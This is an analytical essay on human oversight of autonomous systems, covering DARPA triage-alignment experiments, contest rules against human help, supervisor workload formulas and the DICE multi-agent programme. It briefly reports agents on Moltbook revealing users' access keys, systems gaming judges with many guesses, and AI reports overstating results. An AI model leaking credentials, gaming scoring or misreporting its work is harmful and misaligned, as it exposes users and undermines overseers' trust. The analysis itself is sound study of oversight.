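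McVay and colleagues also give an odds ratio of 2.75 for the effect of alignment on delegation, meaning that each additional unit of alignment multiplies the odds of choosing the aligned software by that amount. For a medic equally likely to choose either system, one more unit would raise the probability of choosing the aligned one from 50% to 73%. But the presentation does not state what a unit is. If it is the whole scale from 0 to 1, an improvement of 0.1 would raise the probability only to between 52% and 53%. If it is one standard deviation, a typical difference between scores, the effect is large. The odds ratio supports the claim that more alignment goes with more delegation, but it does not show how much alignment a developer would need.

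The presentation probably dates from after April 2025, when the programme's second phase began, because matching several attributes at once was a goal of that phase. Staff of Kitware and BBN, which built parts of what the experiment tested, co-wrote it, although DARPA had kept evaluation and development in separate organisations. The closest full paper is *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), which followed a four-page conference paper, *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI* (Summerville, Marti and colleagues, 2025). The full paper reports two experiments with a different set of attributes. It supports McVay's general finding but does not establish what the odds ratio means.

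Britain ran its own version in October 2025, when Dstl tested military medics at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. Researchers measured each participant's merit focus, affiliation focus, and attitudes to quality and quantity of life, first at a desktop computer and then in virtual reality. Participants then reviewed the decisions of a "medic", which was actually an AI either aligned or misaligned with them, and decided whether they would delegate to it. Dstl gave no results when it described the trial in March 2026, so the trial cannot yet confirm or contradict the American findings.

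### Does a like-minded system make good decisions?

A medic may prefer software that shares her attitudes simply because she likes being agreed with, whether or not the software decides well. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study for the programme in which 263 civilians with no medical training saw triage decisions by an AI. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI's choice matched the participant's own. Agreement raised their trust even though they lacked the expertise to recognise a good decision.

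Expertise may not solve this problem. Clinicians often cannot reliably tell correct AI recommendations from incorrect ones, according to the 2026 review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. DARPA could fairly reply that, where attitudes are concerned, the decisions in its programme have no correct answer. But difficult decisions also rest on facts, such as whether a man is bleeding internally, and software can get those wrong. DARPA gave the algorithms the facts in a form they could read directly, so that the quality of their perception would not limit the research. This was sensible for studying attitudes, but the experiments therefore provide little evidence of how the software would cope with a misread pulse.

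Doctors agree about many cases in ordinary emergency triage, which makes it possible to separate attitudes from knowledge. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that advises people whether to seek care. Doctors had judged 64 of the 576 written cases to be clear emergencies. The service recognised only 48% of those, and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily.

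The service might have failed to recognise the emergencies or placed too much weight on avoiding unnecessary visits. To find out which, Yamin and colleagues asked several language models how likely each patient was to need emergency care, and asked separately what the patient should do. The two answers imply a *cost ratio*, which is how many times worse the model treats a missed emergency than an unnecessary visit. A model with a ratio of R should send a patient to hospital whenever the probability of an emergency is above 1/(1 + R), which is 50% at a ratio of 1 and about 17% at a ratio of 5.

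All the models were good at judging which patients were in more danger. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, they would rate the emergency as more likely to need urgent care at least 95% of the time. Much of the difference in their advice therefore came from how they weighed missed emergencies against wasted visits. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times worse than a wasted visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50% without more unnecessary referrals. Some capable models followed the stated ratios closely. Claude models adjusted their advice in the right direction but by less, and the smallest models hardly changed theirs when they answered without reasoning first.

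This strengthens the case that developers can steer a model's priorities with plain instructions, as *ALIGN* does. But Yamin and colleagues found that a model without stated priorities still has some, and that these vary widely between models, so the baseline in DARPA's experiment is not neutral. If its default attitudes are unusual among medics, aligned software will beat it easily, and part of the 85% may reflect the choice of a weak baseline.

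Even after allowing for its priorities, which made it less likely to send people to hospital, ChatGPT Health missed more emergencies than GPT-5-mini's own probability estimates implied. A system could therefore share a surgeon's values exactly, and her patients could still die because its decisions don't reflect the information it has. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person deciding whether to delegate should consider how closely the other party shares her values, how accurate its beliefs are and what actions are open to it. To delegate every possible problem, she would need near-perfect agreement on values and complete trust in the other party's beliefs. Triage at one outpost is much narrower and presumably demands less, but an alignment score still measures only agreement on values.

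### Whose attitudes should the software copy?

Some of the attributes are also morally questionable. A medic with a high affiliation focus treats her own comrades first, and software aligned with her will do the same, perhaps more consistently than she would. If she takes part in the blinded experiment, she is likely to approve of the software's choices, but her approval isn't evidence that strangers ought to wait.

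There is still a reasonable argument for copying individuals. *From Talk to Triage*, a paper that draws on medical triage, argues that no fixed set of universal values suits every task and user, and that developers should build systems they can align with particular people and situations. Somebody's attitudes will shape the ranking in any case, and a colonel who is responsible for a hospital has a better claim to set it than a programmer. But this supports letting her adjust only some attributes. A hospital could let her set the tolerance of risk while keeping affiliation focus at zero for everyone.

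The experiments measured trust among medics, not casualties, and a medic's willingness to delegate doesn't amount to a patient's consent. Patients may disagree with the medics. In *Patients’ Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine*, a 2026 survey of Europeans with life-threatening heart disease, respondents largely rejected letting algorithms decide who should receive an implanted defibrillator, a device that shocks the heart back into rhythm. People lying wounded at an outpost with no doctor available might answer differently.

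### Would people delegate with lives at stake?

Blinding the participants makes the experiment fair but less realistic, because in operational use a medic would know that she was handing patients to a machine. Evidence on how that would affect her is mixed. Smith and colleagues cite Bigman and Gray (2018), who found that people prefer humans to make life-and-death decisions in medicine and war, and Candrian and Scherer (2022), who found that people were more willing to delegate to an AI because it seemed easier to control. Researchers could test the effect by telling half the participants the truth and comparing the two groups.

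Participants also read the software's decisions before choosing whether to delegate, whereas someone who lets a system decide alone has to commit before it decides. Past decisions are a reasonable guide to future ones, and Cohn and colleagues did ask participants about delegating similar decisions in future. But nobody in these experiments faced real consequences from the software's decisions. Under DARPA's definition, trust means accepting vulnerability, and a medic who picks the wrong software in a simulation risks very little.

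McVay and colleagues narrowed part of this gap with virtual reality. They found that people's answers to the probes predicted what they did in a more open simulation, including the order in which they treated casualties and how they responded to a threat. This suggests that the attributes describe behaviour as well as answers on a form, but the study did not test whether people would let software take over.

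The team proposes several uses for the software. It could serve as an emergency back-up, which might mean working off the loop after the medic is knocked unconscious. It could also help decision-makers understand the trade-offs between courses of action, or support people who speak for a patient. A person would still make the decision in those last two uses, and the important question there is whether like-minded advice improves the person's choices. The experiments measured trust in the software instead, and a medic who trusts an adviser because it agrees with her may be less likely to notice when they are both wrong.

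## Why do tests forbid human help, and what have they shown?

A medic who may correct triage software during a test can make a poor system look almost as good as a much better one. This is the main reason for keeping people out of a test. DARPA barred human help from a race for driverless vehicles almost two decades before In the Moment, and later did the same in contests for software that repairs other software.

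### What a helper does to the score

Suppose that software has to judge something with a right answer, such as whether each casualty is bleeding internally. Let *p* be the probability that the software is right by itself. The medic's *catch rate*, *c*, is the share of its wrong decisions that she corrects, and her *false override rate*, *f*, is the share of its right decisions that she turns into wrong ones. The pair reaches the right answer if the software is right and she leaves it alone, or if the software is wrong and she corrects it. The probability that the pair is right is therefore

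T = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c.

If a medic catches 80% of the software's mistakes and never changes a correct decision to a wrong one, then c = 0.8 and f = 0. With software that is right half the time, the pair scores 50% plus four-fifths of the other 50%, or 90%. With software that is right 70% of the time, the pair scores 94%, so the medic's help shrinks the gap between the two systems from 20 points to 4.

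In general, each extra point of accuracy in the software adds 1 − c − f points to the pair's score. In the example, this was 0.2. If the medic also spoiled one right decision in ten, it would be 0.1, and the gap would shrink to 2 points. If c and f add up to 1, the software's accuracy does not affect the pair's score. For example, suppose a medic ignores the software and is right 90% of the time. She corrects 90% of its mistakes, spoils 10% of its right answers, and scores 90% whatever it proposes.

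Smaller gaps between systems take more cases to detect. A common rough threshold for ruling out chance is a gap at least twice its standard error. To meet it, testers need about 46 cases per system to tell a score of 50% from one of 70%, but about 366 to tell 90% from 94%, and the medic has to work through all of them.

Testers could try to subtract the medic's contribution afterwards, but they would need to know accurately what share of the software's mistakes she catches. Suppose she and the software together are right 94% of the time, she never changes a right decision to a wrong one, and the testers know only that she catches between 70% and 85% of mistakes. The software alone could then be wrong anywhere from 20% to 40% of the time, and it would be working alone at the outpost once the second explosion had knocked the medic out.

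In a contest, differences between human helpers can reverse the ranking. A team whose software is right 60% of the time, with an expert who catches 90% of its mistakes, scores 96%. A rival whose software is right 75% of the time scores only 87.5% if its helper catches half. Organisers could average out these differences by assigning many helpers to the systems at random, but they would need to recruit and pay them all. Using the same helper for every team would be cheaper, but she would get tired and would remember casualties she had seen while helping earlier teams. Software, by contrast, can be returned to the same starting state as often as testers like, so another laboratory can repeat the test.

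The formula requires right answers, which the difficult decisions in DARPA's In the Moment programme lack. The programme instead scores software by how closely it resembles a chosen medic. The same problem arises if "right" means "what that medic would have chosen", because anyone who edited the ranking during the test would change the resemblance for reasons unrelated to the software.

### Driverless vehicles in the desert

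Congress wanted a third of the US military's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. To speed up the research, DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle completed a desert route fastest, within a limit of ten hours. The April 2003 version of DARPA's *Rules* required each vehicle to carry all its computing on board and have "no external communication". The exceptions were an emergency stop, public navigation signals, and automatic equipment at a checkpoint. Teams had to remove any remote controls before the start and could not touch a vehicle once it was on the route.

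DARPA also promised that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup truck could get over or around every obstruction, so a person steering by radio would have had a good chance of finishing. But that person would have supplied the skill that DARPA wanted to measure. In March 2004, fifteen vehicles attempted the route without human help, and the best covered about 7 of the 142 miles, as DARPA (2006) reported to Congress. One crashed into a fence, and another went into reverse after encountering sagebrush.

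For the second race, in October 2005, DARPA doubled the prize and required vehicles to "demonstrate fully autonomous behavior and operation at all times". Five of the 23 finalists completed the 132-mile course. Stanford University's vehicle won at an average of 19.1 miles per hour, and three others finished well within the time limit. The fifth averaged 10.2 miles per hour, taking about thirteen hours. The courses differed, so comparing 7 miles with 132 miles measures progress only roughly, but the improvement can't have come from better remote drivers.

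In the 2005 race, a DARPA crew followed each vehicle and could stop it by radio if a dangerous situation was developing. This put humans on the loop for safety, but the crew could not help a vehicle find its way. The organisers controlled the stop switch, rather than the teams competing for the prize. Testers can therefore ban human help with a task and still have people supervise the machine for safety.

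The ban also left people free to prepare. Teams spent months on their vehicles and received the exact route two hours before the start. DARPA had kept the surrounding area closed since late July to stop them from surveying the route. The race therefore measured what a vehicle could do after people had finished working on it, and no test without human help can measure more than that.

The third event, the Urban Challenge, took place on 3 November 2007 at a former air base in California. Vehicles had to merge, pass, park and negotiate intersections. According to DARPA, it was the first time autonomous vehicles had met both manned and unmanned traffic in an urban environment. Eighty-nine teams applied, and DARPA invited 35 to the qualifying event. Six vehicles finished the final, and Carnegie Mellon University's won.

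An army could accept all these results and still put a remote driver in charge of every truck. The races showed how far a vehicle could get alone, which would help a commander decide how many trucks one driver could look after, or predict what would happen if the radio failed.

### Software that repairs software

DARPA then applied the same kind of rule to computer security. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, competing systems had to find and repair flaws in programs by themselves. According to *CGC Rules* (2014), existing defences relied on human analysts, who studied software and wrote down what to look for. DARPA wanted "fully autonomous defense", in which a system would reason about software and produce that knowledge itself, so a human helper would have defeated the purpose. DARPA therefore ran the contest on a closed, monitored network. Mayhem, a system from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure,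 won the final in August 2016.

That contest used software written for the purpose. Its successor, the AI Cyber Challenge, used real open-source software, though the organisers had inserted most of the flaws, and gave competitors access to large language models. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in 2025. Their systems ran for 142.7 hours on 53 projects, 48 of which counted towards the score, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study based on the competition's records and the finalists' code. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models.

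Human interaction was "strictly prohibited" in the final of DARPA's AIxCC, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the New York company whose system came second. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) set out how the organisers would enforce this. They revoked each team's access to its own system when a round opened and restored it only after the round closed. During the round, a system could reach the organisers' servers, approved commercial language models and whatever it needed to build and run the projects, but not the rest of the internet. DARPA warned that it would treat any attempt to get around these limits as malicious, which was a ground for disqualification.

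The rules allowed outside connections because the language models ran on other companies' computers, but the organisers excluded outside people and any outside computing they had not approved. Without the restriction on computing, a rich team could have bought a better score despite the fixed budgets.

The scoring process can also help a competitor. A system that submits hundreds of guesses and checks which ones succeed is using the judges as a source of answers. DARPA discouraged this by multiplying the score on each project by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of a system's submissions that were accurate. At 90% accuracy the penalty is negligible, and at 50% it is about 6%. The penalties decided second place. The system built by the company Theori had more points than Trail of Bits' before the penalties, but it lost 16.3 points to them and finished 8.7 points behind.

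### What the 2025 final measured

Together the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The same announcement gives the repair rate as 68% of the flaws identified, but 43 is 68% of all 63 flaws and 80% of the 54 they found. No single system did this well. Trail of Bits' system, for example, found 28 flaws and repaired 19. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25.

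In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%. Since nobody helped the systems in either round, better human assistance cannot explain the rise. Better software does not explain all of it either, because the projects changed and the finalists had far more freedom in how they set up their systems.

Fixed budgets also made it possible to measure cost. The seven teams spent $359,000 of their combined $945,000 budget, including $82,000 on language models, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task and compares this with the rewards companies pay people for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

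That comparison makes the machines look cheaper than they were. At $152 each, $359,000 would pay for roughly 2,360 successes, far more than the number of different flaws. Many of the successes must have been repeats or overlaps between teams, and one system produced over 1,200 demonstrations of a single flaw before it crashed. Dividing the total by the 43 planted flaws that at least one team repaired gives about $8,300 each. That figure is too high, because it ignores the genuine flaws and includes the cost of seven competitors doing the same work. Still, testers could not have calculated either figure properly if experts had been helping without recording their hours.

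Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking depended heavily on which systems kept running. Team Atlanta, a group of university and Samsung researchers, won with 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4. It built most of its lead in the later phases, when its closest rivals had stopped working. The second-placed system showed no activity after the third of seven phases, and the third-placed one showed none after the fourth. In laboratory conditions, basic existing tools could find or repair about half of the planted flaws. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that only applied such tools reliably would have ranked in the top three.

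Letting an engineer restart crashed systems would have hidden this weakness. The crashes are among the contest's most useful results for anyone who plans to leave such software unattended for a week. Excluding people kept human help from affecting the scores, but the crashes made the scores a worse guide to how well each system finds flaws, because a system that had stopped scored nothing on problems it might have solved. The organisers could have measured skill and stability separately by letting a referee restart systems, without giving any other help, and counting the restarts.

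People were also needed afterwards to judge the repairs. Zhang and colleagues gave two simple repair programs the same planted flaws and had two reviewers check every repair that passed the automatic tests. The reviewers rejected 20 of 53 repairs from one program and 26 of 57 from the other. Some of the rejected repairs only suppressed the symptom, and others changed what the software did in ways the tests did not cover. A company could therefore sensibly let such a system work alone overnight and have a programmer read its repairs in the morning.

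### AI agents on their own

Researchers now often test AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with software tools, by leaving them to work alone. For example, researchers might ask a model to invent a method for training AI, then compare it with a human-devised method the model has not seen. If an expert suggested even one good idea, nobody could tell how much of the result was the model's own work. The researchers would still have to test the method themselves, because its performance might be overstated in the model's report.

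A newer model might do better only because its training data included a description of the human method. Cutting an agent off from people during a test doesn't prevent this, because the human help came before the test began. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge had tried to prevent it by writing most of the flaws specially for the competition, and DARPA banned models that worked like a lookup table of known projects and their flaws.

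A person can also help without giving advice, by running the software several times and keeping the best answer. If software is right 70% of the time and its attempts are independent, three attempts will include at least one right answer 97% of the time. In operational use, there may be only one attempt and nobody to choose the best answer.

Testers can also do the opposite and give credit only if the software succeeds on every try. If its errors are independent, software that is right 97% of the time will be right three times in a row only 91% of the time. A supervisor who corrected occasional errors would not notice this difference, but it matters for a system that works through a long list alone. At the outpost, the same software would have only a 30% chance of assessing all forty casualties correctly.

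### A contest with one supervisor

DARPA has not always barred human help. In its Subterranean Challenge, which ended in September 2021, teams of robots searched tunnels, underground city structures and caves for objects that would indicate human presence. Once the robots were inside, one person per team could communicate with them, as far as the radio links allowed.

Team MARBLE, from the University of Colorado Boulder, came third in the final with two walking and two wheeled robots. They found 18 of 40 objects and explored 48% of the course in an hour. In *Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems*, Biggie and Heckman (2022) recorded every time the supervisor intervened after launch.

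| What the supervisor did | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drove a walking robot into a narrow cave passage | 4 minutes | Much more of the course explored |
| Drove the other walking robot through fog | 10 minutes | Much more of the course explored |
| Turned a wheeled robot back from the exit | 24 seconds | Little effect on the area explored |
| Tried to guide a walking robot down some stairs | 3 minutes 20 seconds | Failed |
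| Turned the other wheeled robot back from the exit | 21 seconds | Little effect on the area explored |

Two of the five interventions made most of the difference, so the count alone would be misleading. The log is also more informative than a lower score from an unsupervised run would have been, because it shows what the robots lacked. Both walking robots were physically able to go on. One stayed out of the cave because the team had set it to keep a safe distance from walls, and the other avoided the fog because its planning software estimated that it would map little new space there. The supervisor knew that narrow passages in caves often open out, and judged the risk of losing one of the four robots acceptable.

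We can't tell from the log how the robots would have done alone. Biggie and Heckman compared the final with a simulated run that had no supervisor. The simulated robots explored about as much of the urban section as the real ones, but substantially less of the tunnels and caves. This suggests that the supervisor mattered a good deal, although simulated robots also differ from real ones in other ways. To be certain, the team would have needed to send the real robots in again without the supervisor, but the comparison would have been unfair because they would already have had a map from the first run.

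### The case for testing with people

A solo test measures p, but a hospital that plans to have a medic approve every decision needs to know T. If the same software is right 70% of the time, the final decisions are right 94% of the time with the attentive medic from the first example. With a medic who catches only 20% of the software's mistakes and changes 10% of its right decisions to wrong ones, they are right 69% of the time, slightly less often than with the software alone.

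A system that scores higher when tested alone can do worse when paired with a person. Suppose that one system is right 80% of the time but makes plausible mistakes, of which a medic catches 20%. Another is right only 75% of the time, but its mistakes are obvious and she catches 80%. If she spoils no right decisions, the first pair scores 84% and the second 95%, so a hospital that chose by the solo scores would buy the wrong system. Only experiments that include people can show how often they actually catch mistakes.

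Testers can also allow help and count it. Self-driving car companies do this when they test on public roads with a driver at the wheel. A *disengagement* is an occasion when the driver takes over or the software hands back control. California has required companies to report their disengagements, and people often judge the software by the number of miles per disengagement.

Testers can combine such a count with the pair's score to solve the problem raised in the first example. If the medic never spoils a right decision, every intervention turns a wrong decision into a right one, so the software's own accuracy is the pair's score minus the intervention rate. The three rows below all describe a pair that is right 94% of the time. A tester can tell them apart by counting the corrections, but not from the final answers alone.

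| Software right by itself | Medic's catch rate | Corrections per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 14 |
| 70% | 80% | 24 |
| 60% | 85% | 34 |

The number of corrections is much less useful without the score. Four corrections in a hundred could come from software that is right 95% of the time and a medic who catches 80% of its mistakes, or from software that is right 80% of the time and a medic who catches 20%. The first pair is right 99% of the time and the second 84%. Likewise, few disengagements may mean that the car drives well or that the driver isn't paying attention. They may also mean that the company tested on easy roads or told its drivers to wait longer before taking over, so figures from different companies are hard to compare.

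When each decision stands alone and has an answer that testers can check, an even simpler method is to save the software's proposal before the medic sees it, then mark both the proposal and her final answer. This gives the testers p, T, c and f from one test without excluding anybody. It is a serious objection to a blanket ban on human help during evaluation, at least for decisions of this kind.

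The method fails when one decision affects the next. If the medic sends the soldiers to casualty 9 instead of casualty 17, the software's next ranking starts from a situation that she created, and perhaps improved. If a driver brakes early, nobody learns whether the car would have stopped for the cyclist. Engineers can replay the moment in a simulator, but the result depends on how well the simulator imitates the cyclist. In a desert race or a week of unattended software repair, one early failure can change everything that follows, so testers have to leave the machine alone to find out what it would do.

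### Testing both ways

DARPA's most recent contest in this field, the Triage Challenge, combines the two approaches. The contest, which is separate from In the Moment, is for drones and ground robots that find casualties after a disaster and assess their injuries from a distance. It held its final in November 2026. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) treated human help with judging casualties differently from human help with steering.

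Every part of judging casualties had to be "fully autonomous, without any human intervention on all courses". Team members could not mark a casualty on an image, take a photograph, or confirm or reject a triage category the system proposed. During the component tests, they could talk to colleagues at the launch area only by monitored radio, and describing the casualties over it would disqualify the run.

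All teams had to be able to take control of a robot in an emergency, and on some courses they could steer throughout. DARPA measured this help by timing how long operators spent in a marked zone around the controls, counting each entry as at least one second. To qualify for the last stage, a team had to show that its robots could operate fully autonomously for at least 60% of each run on the first three courses.

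Those courses, and a fourth, tested separate abilities: finding casualties, sorting them quickly, identifying their injuries and measuring their pulse and breathing. The four best teams then went on to lanes in which real medics used the system to find and treat people. Half of the score depended on how quickly and accurately the machines located and sorted casualties, a fifth on the share of severely injured casualties that the medics treated in time, and the rest on choosing whom to evacuate. DARPA reserved the grand prize for this stage. Violante (2026) reports in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* that the University of Maryland's team, RoboScout, won the challenge and $1.5 million with drones and Spot robots.

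Because the components had separate scores, a team with excellent medics could not use them to hide software that missed injuries. A system that did well alone but confused its users would lose points at the end, when the medics came in and the largest prize was at stake. The design is expensive, since it needs robots, actors, medics and several days of runs, but it avoids having to guess T from p or p from T. DARPA's *Surgical*, the page for a newer robotic surgery competition with $3.5 million in prizes, also lists working alongside a surgeon and performing surgical tasks autonomously as separate capabilities.

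In the Triage Challenge, the ban on human judgement applied only to the test. DARPA described the intended product as decision support that would direct medics to the casualties most urgently in need of a hands-on examination. A medic could therefore confirm a triage category after a real explosion, although a team member who did so during the test would have broken the rules. The In the Moment programme's exclusion also covers operational use, which the calculations that support excluding people from tests do not justify.

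## When can a person not act in time?

In operational use, the usual argument for excluding people is that they would delay the system. A decision may be due before anyone can think about it, the person may have no working connection to the machine, or she may have too many machines to look after in the time available. These limits rule out different kinds of human involvement, so it matters which one a designer relies on.

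### Seconds to decide

A person waiting for a light to come on can press a button about a quarter of a second after it does. Recognising something unexpected and choosing a response often takes a second or more, and weighing reasons takes even longer.

Suppose a child steps into the road 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour. If the car slows by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 12 metres to stop, so the brakes must come on within about 0.6 seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would travel 21 metres before braking, so the car hits the child at full speed. An automatic system that reacts in 0.3 seconds stops the car after about 16 metres, but if it had to wait for the driver's approval, it would brake too late. In electronic trading, firms compete over millionths of a second, so people can write and watch the trading programs but cannot approve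 each order.

Missile defence usually allows more time, and trained crews can use it. The destroyer USS Carney spent months defending ships in the Red Sea against the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. Its commander said the crew had nine to 20 seconds to detect a ballistic missile, decide whether they could engage it and make sure nobody was on deck (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). He did not say how much of this the ship's systems did.

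Low-flying missiles are harder to stop because the curve of the earth hides them until they are close. A ship may have as little as 10 seconds' warning of a low-flying hypersonic missile, according to a US Navy research topic reposted by the contracts website HigherGov. Part of that time is taken up by the flight of the ship's own missile. The Sea Sparrow, a common ship-defence missile, takes six to 25 seconds to reach a target at its best range, according to the National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001). Even a six-second flight would leave only four seconds to track the target, decide and launch. The Academies describe the Sea Sparrow's fire control as "manned only to intervene in automatic process", which makes it a human-on-the-loop system.

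A warship's last defence against a missile is a close-in weapon such as the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun. The US Navy built such weapons for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times" (Kunstmann, 2025, *Close-in Weapons Systems*). In January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's close-in weapon shot it down, according to the military news site SOFX, citing CNN. Ships had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more. A cruise missile flying at a plausible 270 metres per second covers eight miles in 48 seconds and one mile in six seconds.

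People can sometimes decide beforehand what they would not have time to decide during an attack. *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) describes a US Navy system whose operators enter rules for automatic and semi-automatic firing, then monitor what the system does. In the paper's fictional example, officers enter these rules early in the evening. When an aircraft later leaves the commercial traffic and launches missiles, the officers assess the targets, engage some semi-automatically and switch to fully automatic for the last ones. The battle takes less than five minutes.

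Earlier detection can also extend a physical deadline. The Navy's research topic was about giving ships more warning by putting a radar in the air. Over the sea, a radar can detect a missile up to about 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres away, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 10 metres from about 31 kilometres away. An equally good radar on an aircraft 3,000 metres above the ship could detect it from about 240 kilometres, which would turn ten seconds of warning into more than a minute. Better sensors may therefore be an alternative to removing the person, although an airborne radar requires someone to keep the aircraft flying.

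### When the connection fails

Even with enough time to act, a person needs a working link to the machine. In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio signals that control small drones. A drone that relies on its pilot for every step then hovers, lands, flies home or crashes. Both sides have responded with software that keeps following a target the pilot has already selected, so the drone can finish its flight without the pilot. They also use drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect. The cable keeps the pilot in control but adds weight and limits the drone's range.

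If a connection works 90% of the time, software that needs a person's approval can't act during the other 10%, while software that a person can veto keeps acting with nobody able to stop it. In war, these outages are unlikely to be random, because the enemy will try to jam the signal when it matters most. In Whitely's fictional battle, a ship outside the data network that the others share survives because its own system fires automatically.

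Over long distances, even a perfect connection can be too slow for a person to intervene. A radio signal takes between about three and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are. When NASA's Perseverance rover landed there in February 2021, the delay was about 11 minutes and the descent took about seven. By the time controllers on Earth learned that the descent had begun, the rover had been on the ground for about four minutes, so nobody could have approved or stopped any part of it. The delay also slows the choice of which rock the rover drills, but scientists can still make that choice because the rock will be there when their instructions arrive.

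The radio at the outpost might fail, so there is good reason to have software that can continue without a distant surgeon's approval. That risk does little to justify ignoring her while she is on the line.

### Too many machines for one person

Researchers who study teams of people and robots use an estimate called *fan-out* for the number of robots that one person can manage. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* (IT) is how long the person spends on it when it needs her. While one robot works unattended, she can serve NT/IT others, so the total is

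fan-out = NT/IT + 1.

If each robot runs unattended for 300 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of her time, she can manage 11.

That is an upper limit, because it assumes that the robots need help exactly in turn and that she never rests. In a standard queueing model where both times vary randomly around the same averages, each of the 11 robots waits about 64 seconds for her to become free, twice as long as the help takes. If she also needs 15 seconds to remember what each robot was doing, the limit falls from 11 to seven.

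The estimate also ignores how long one intervention can leave the other robots without help. In the hour-long final of DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, the supervisor of Team MARBLE's four robots spent about 18 minutes on interventions, according to the log. Dividing the robots' combined 240 minutes of work by 18 suggests that one person could have managed 13 robots. But one intervention lasted ten minutes, during which the other twelve robots would have had no help. The 18 minutes also exclude the time a supervisor has to spend watching the robots to know when to intervene.

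If the medic at the outpost spends 45 seconds reviewing each of the forty casualties, she needs 30 minutes. Someone could easily bleed to death if the soldiers waited for her to finish. But she can send the first soldier as soon as she has approved the first assignment. Suppose there are four soldiers, and each spends five minutes with a casualty before needing a new assignment. With NT = 300 and IT = 45, the fan-out is 7.7, so she could direct up to seven soldiers, more than the four she has.

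The approvals would take 180 of every 345 seconds, or just over half of her time. The main drawback of keeping her in the loop is therefore the treatment she wouldn't have time to give. That may be a good reason to remove the approvals, but it doesn't show that she cannot keep up.

Keeping the ranking up to date would be harder for her. If a casualty's condition can change significantly in ten minutes, she has to recheck each casualty that often. With NT = 600 and IT = 45, she can follow 14 casualties. She would need the software or the soldiers to identify which of the other 26 were getting worse.

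### DARPA's plan for 100,000 agents

DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), an announcement published in June, invites proposals for groups of AI agents that organise themselves. The three-year programme will run entirely in simulation. DARPA argues that future conflicts will unfold "at machine speed" and that central planning is too slow, rigid and predictable for them. It wants agents that form teams, share out work and reconcile conflicting reports "without waiting for a central human or machine planner".

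One of DARPA's suggestions is to auction tasks among agents. A person gives a mission to whichever agents she can reach. An agent with no relevant skill forwards it. An agent that can do part of it bids for that part and announces what remains, and an agent that can do everything left offers to do so. If an agent fails, the others auction its task again without changing the rest of the plan.

The table gives DARPA's targets for the number of agents and messages in each phase. The last two columns are illustrations that assume one person can supervise 11 agents, as in the fan-out example, and takes five seconds to read a message.

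| Phase | Agents | Messages per mission | Supervisors needed | Time for one person to read every message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 5,000 | 46 | 7 hours |
| 2 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 455 | 69 hours |
| 3 | 100,000 | 1 million | 9,091 | 1,389 hours |

Several of these agents can share one vehicle. In one of DARPA's examples, a single drone contains separate agents for navigation, perception and communications. Dividing the last row by three would still leave about 3,000 supervisors, so people could not approve each agent's actions at this scale.

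DARPA nevertheless insists on control, describing a force that acts "without a human explicitly directing every action while remaining under human control". People are involved mainly at the start. DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* (2026) states the goal as a group of agents that works "without continuous human intervention" once somebody has assigned the mission. Software attached to each agent is then supposed to keep it in its role, for example by editing its memory or adjusting the internal activity of its AI model. DARPA expects statistical guarantees of good behaviour rather than certainty.

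Control here means that a person's instructions limit what the agents do. Nobody has to watch them, so the system can be off the loop. But DICE is less strict than In the Moment. When a bidder asked about systems with a human in the loop, DARPA replied that it encouraged diverse approaches and that the simulation could include human agents.

Jha (2026), the programme's manager, warns in *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* that a group of agents with no outside control will drift from its purpose. His evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where one measure of the agents' behaviour fell from 0.526 to 0.488 in three days and some agents revealed their users' access keys. However, he cites an analysis that found people had influenced 55% of the active agents and only 15% were autonomous. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence about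 isolated groups, though it shows that large numbers of agents can misbehave in ways their owners would want to stop.

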